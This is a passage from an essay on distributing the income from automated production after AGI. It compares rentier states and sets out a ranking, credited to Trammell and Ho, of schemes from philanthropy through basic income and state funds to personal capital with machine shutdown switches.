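The dispute is mainly about whether oil keeps autocrats in power. There is much less evidence that oil destroys established democracies, and Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. That is mildly reassuring for countries that already have elections and courts when AI arrives. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so these cases probably understate how independent an automated state could become. Such a state might also resemble Qatar or Kuwait, where citizens receive generous benefits and pay no income tax but have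 limited power over their rulers, and the migrants who do most of the work receive far less. The benefits depend on citizenship, which the rulers define.

Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the essay on capital in the 22nd century, and Anson Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Their paper *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) points out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour has little market value. These payments have lasted for generations, which counts against the claim that only productive people can keep a government's support. But taxpayers support such payments partly because they may need them too, as with pensions, whereas the owner of a robot factory would not expect to need a basic income.

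### How much control to hand out

Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing the income from machines by how much control each gives people over the machines. The table lists them from least to most control.

| Scheme | What people have | What they could do if the money stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The goodwill of the owners | Appeal to them |
| Basic income | A government that taxes firms and pays everyone cash | Vote for a different government |
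| State fund | A government that owns shares and pays out the dividends | Vote for a government that uses its power as a shareholder |
| Personal capital | Shares of their own | Vote as shareholders, or sue |
| Personal capital with switches | Machines they can direct or shut down | Switch them off |

Philanthropy could last if rich owners refused to cooperate with anyone who stopped giving, but a single shock could end it, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. A basic income depends on the government's power to tax firms within its borders, whereas a state fund still receives dividends from a firm that moves abroad. With personal capital, people receive income without the government as a middleman, though Trammell and Ho note that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might influence firms more than millions of small shareholders could.

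A government could also give people cash and let them buy shares if they wanted the security. Trammell and Ho give several reasons this might not be enough. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership protects everyone from a few owners gaining too much power, but individual buyers would ignore that benefit when deciding whether to buy shares. A large fund can also invest in private firms that are closed to small savers.

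Ranking the schemes by control leaves out the aristocrats' problem, which is that existing property can fall behind as new industries grow. Shares that a government hands out in 2030 won't include firms founded in 2040. If newer firms come to earn half of all profits, those shares will cover only the other half, while a tax on profits will cover both. A basic income funded by such a tax keeps up with new industries but depends on the government's willingness to pay it. Personal capital is harder for a government to withhold. A state fund is a reasonable compromise, because it can reinvest some of its dividends in new firms. People could also sell personal capital or lose it to lenders, as many allottees lost their land. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling as a possible safeguard.

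Switches that let owners turn off their machines would replace the power workers lose when nobody needs their labor. Trammell and Ho include them to show how far control could go, and warn that building ways to destroy vital equipment carries immense risks. Just as a strike costs strikers their wages, switching off a machine would cost its owner her income, so the threat would be believable mainly if many people acted together. If a million people each controlled a millionth of the country's machines, an angry owner acting alone could do little damage, and so would have little leverage even if her complaint were just. The switches would also matter less each year if firms built their new machines without them.
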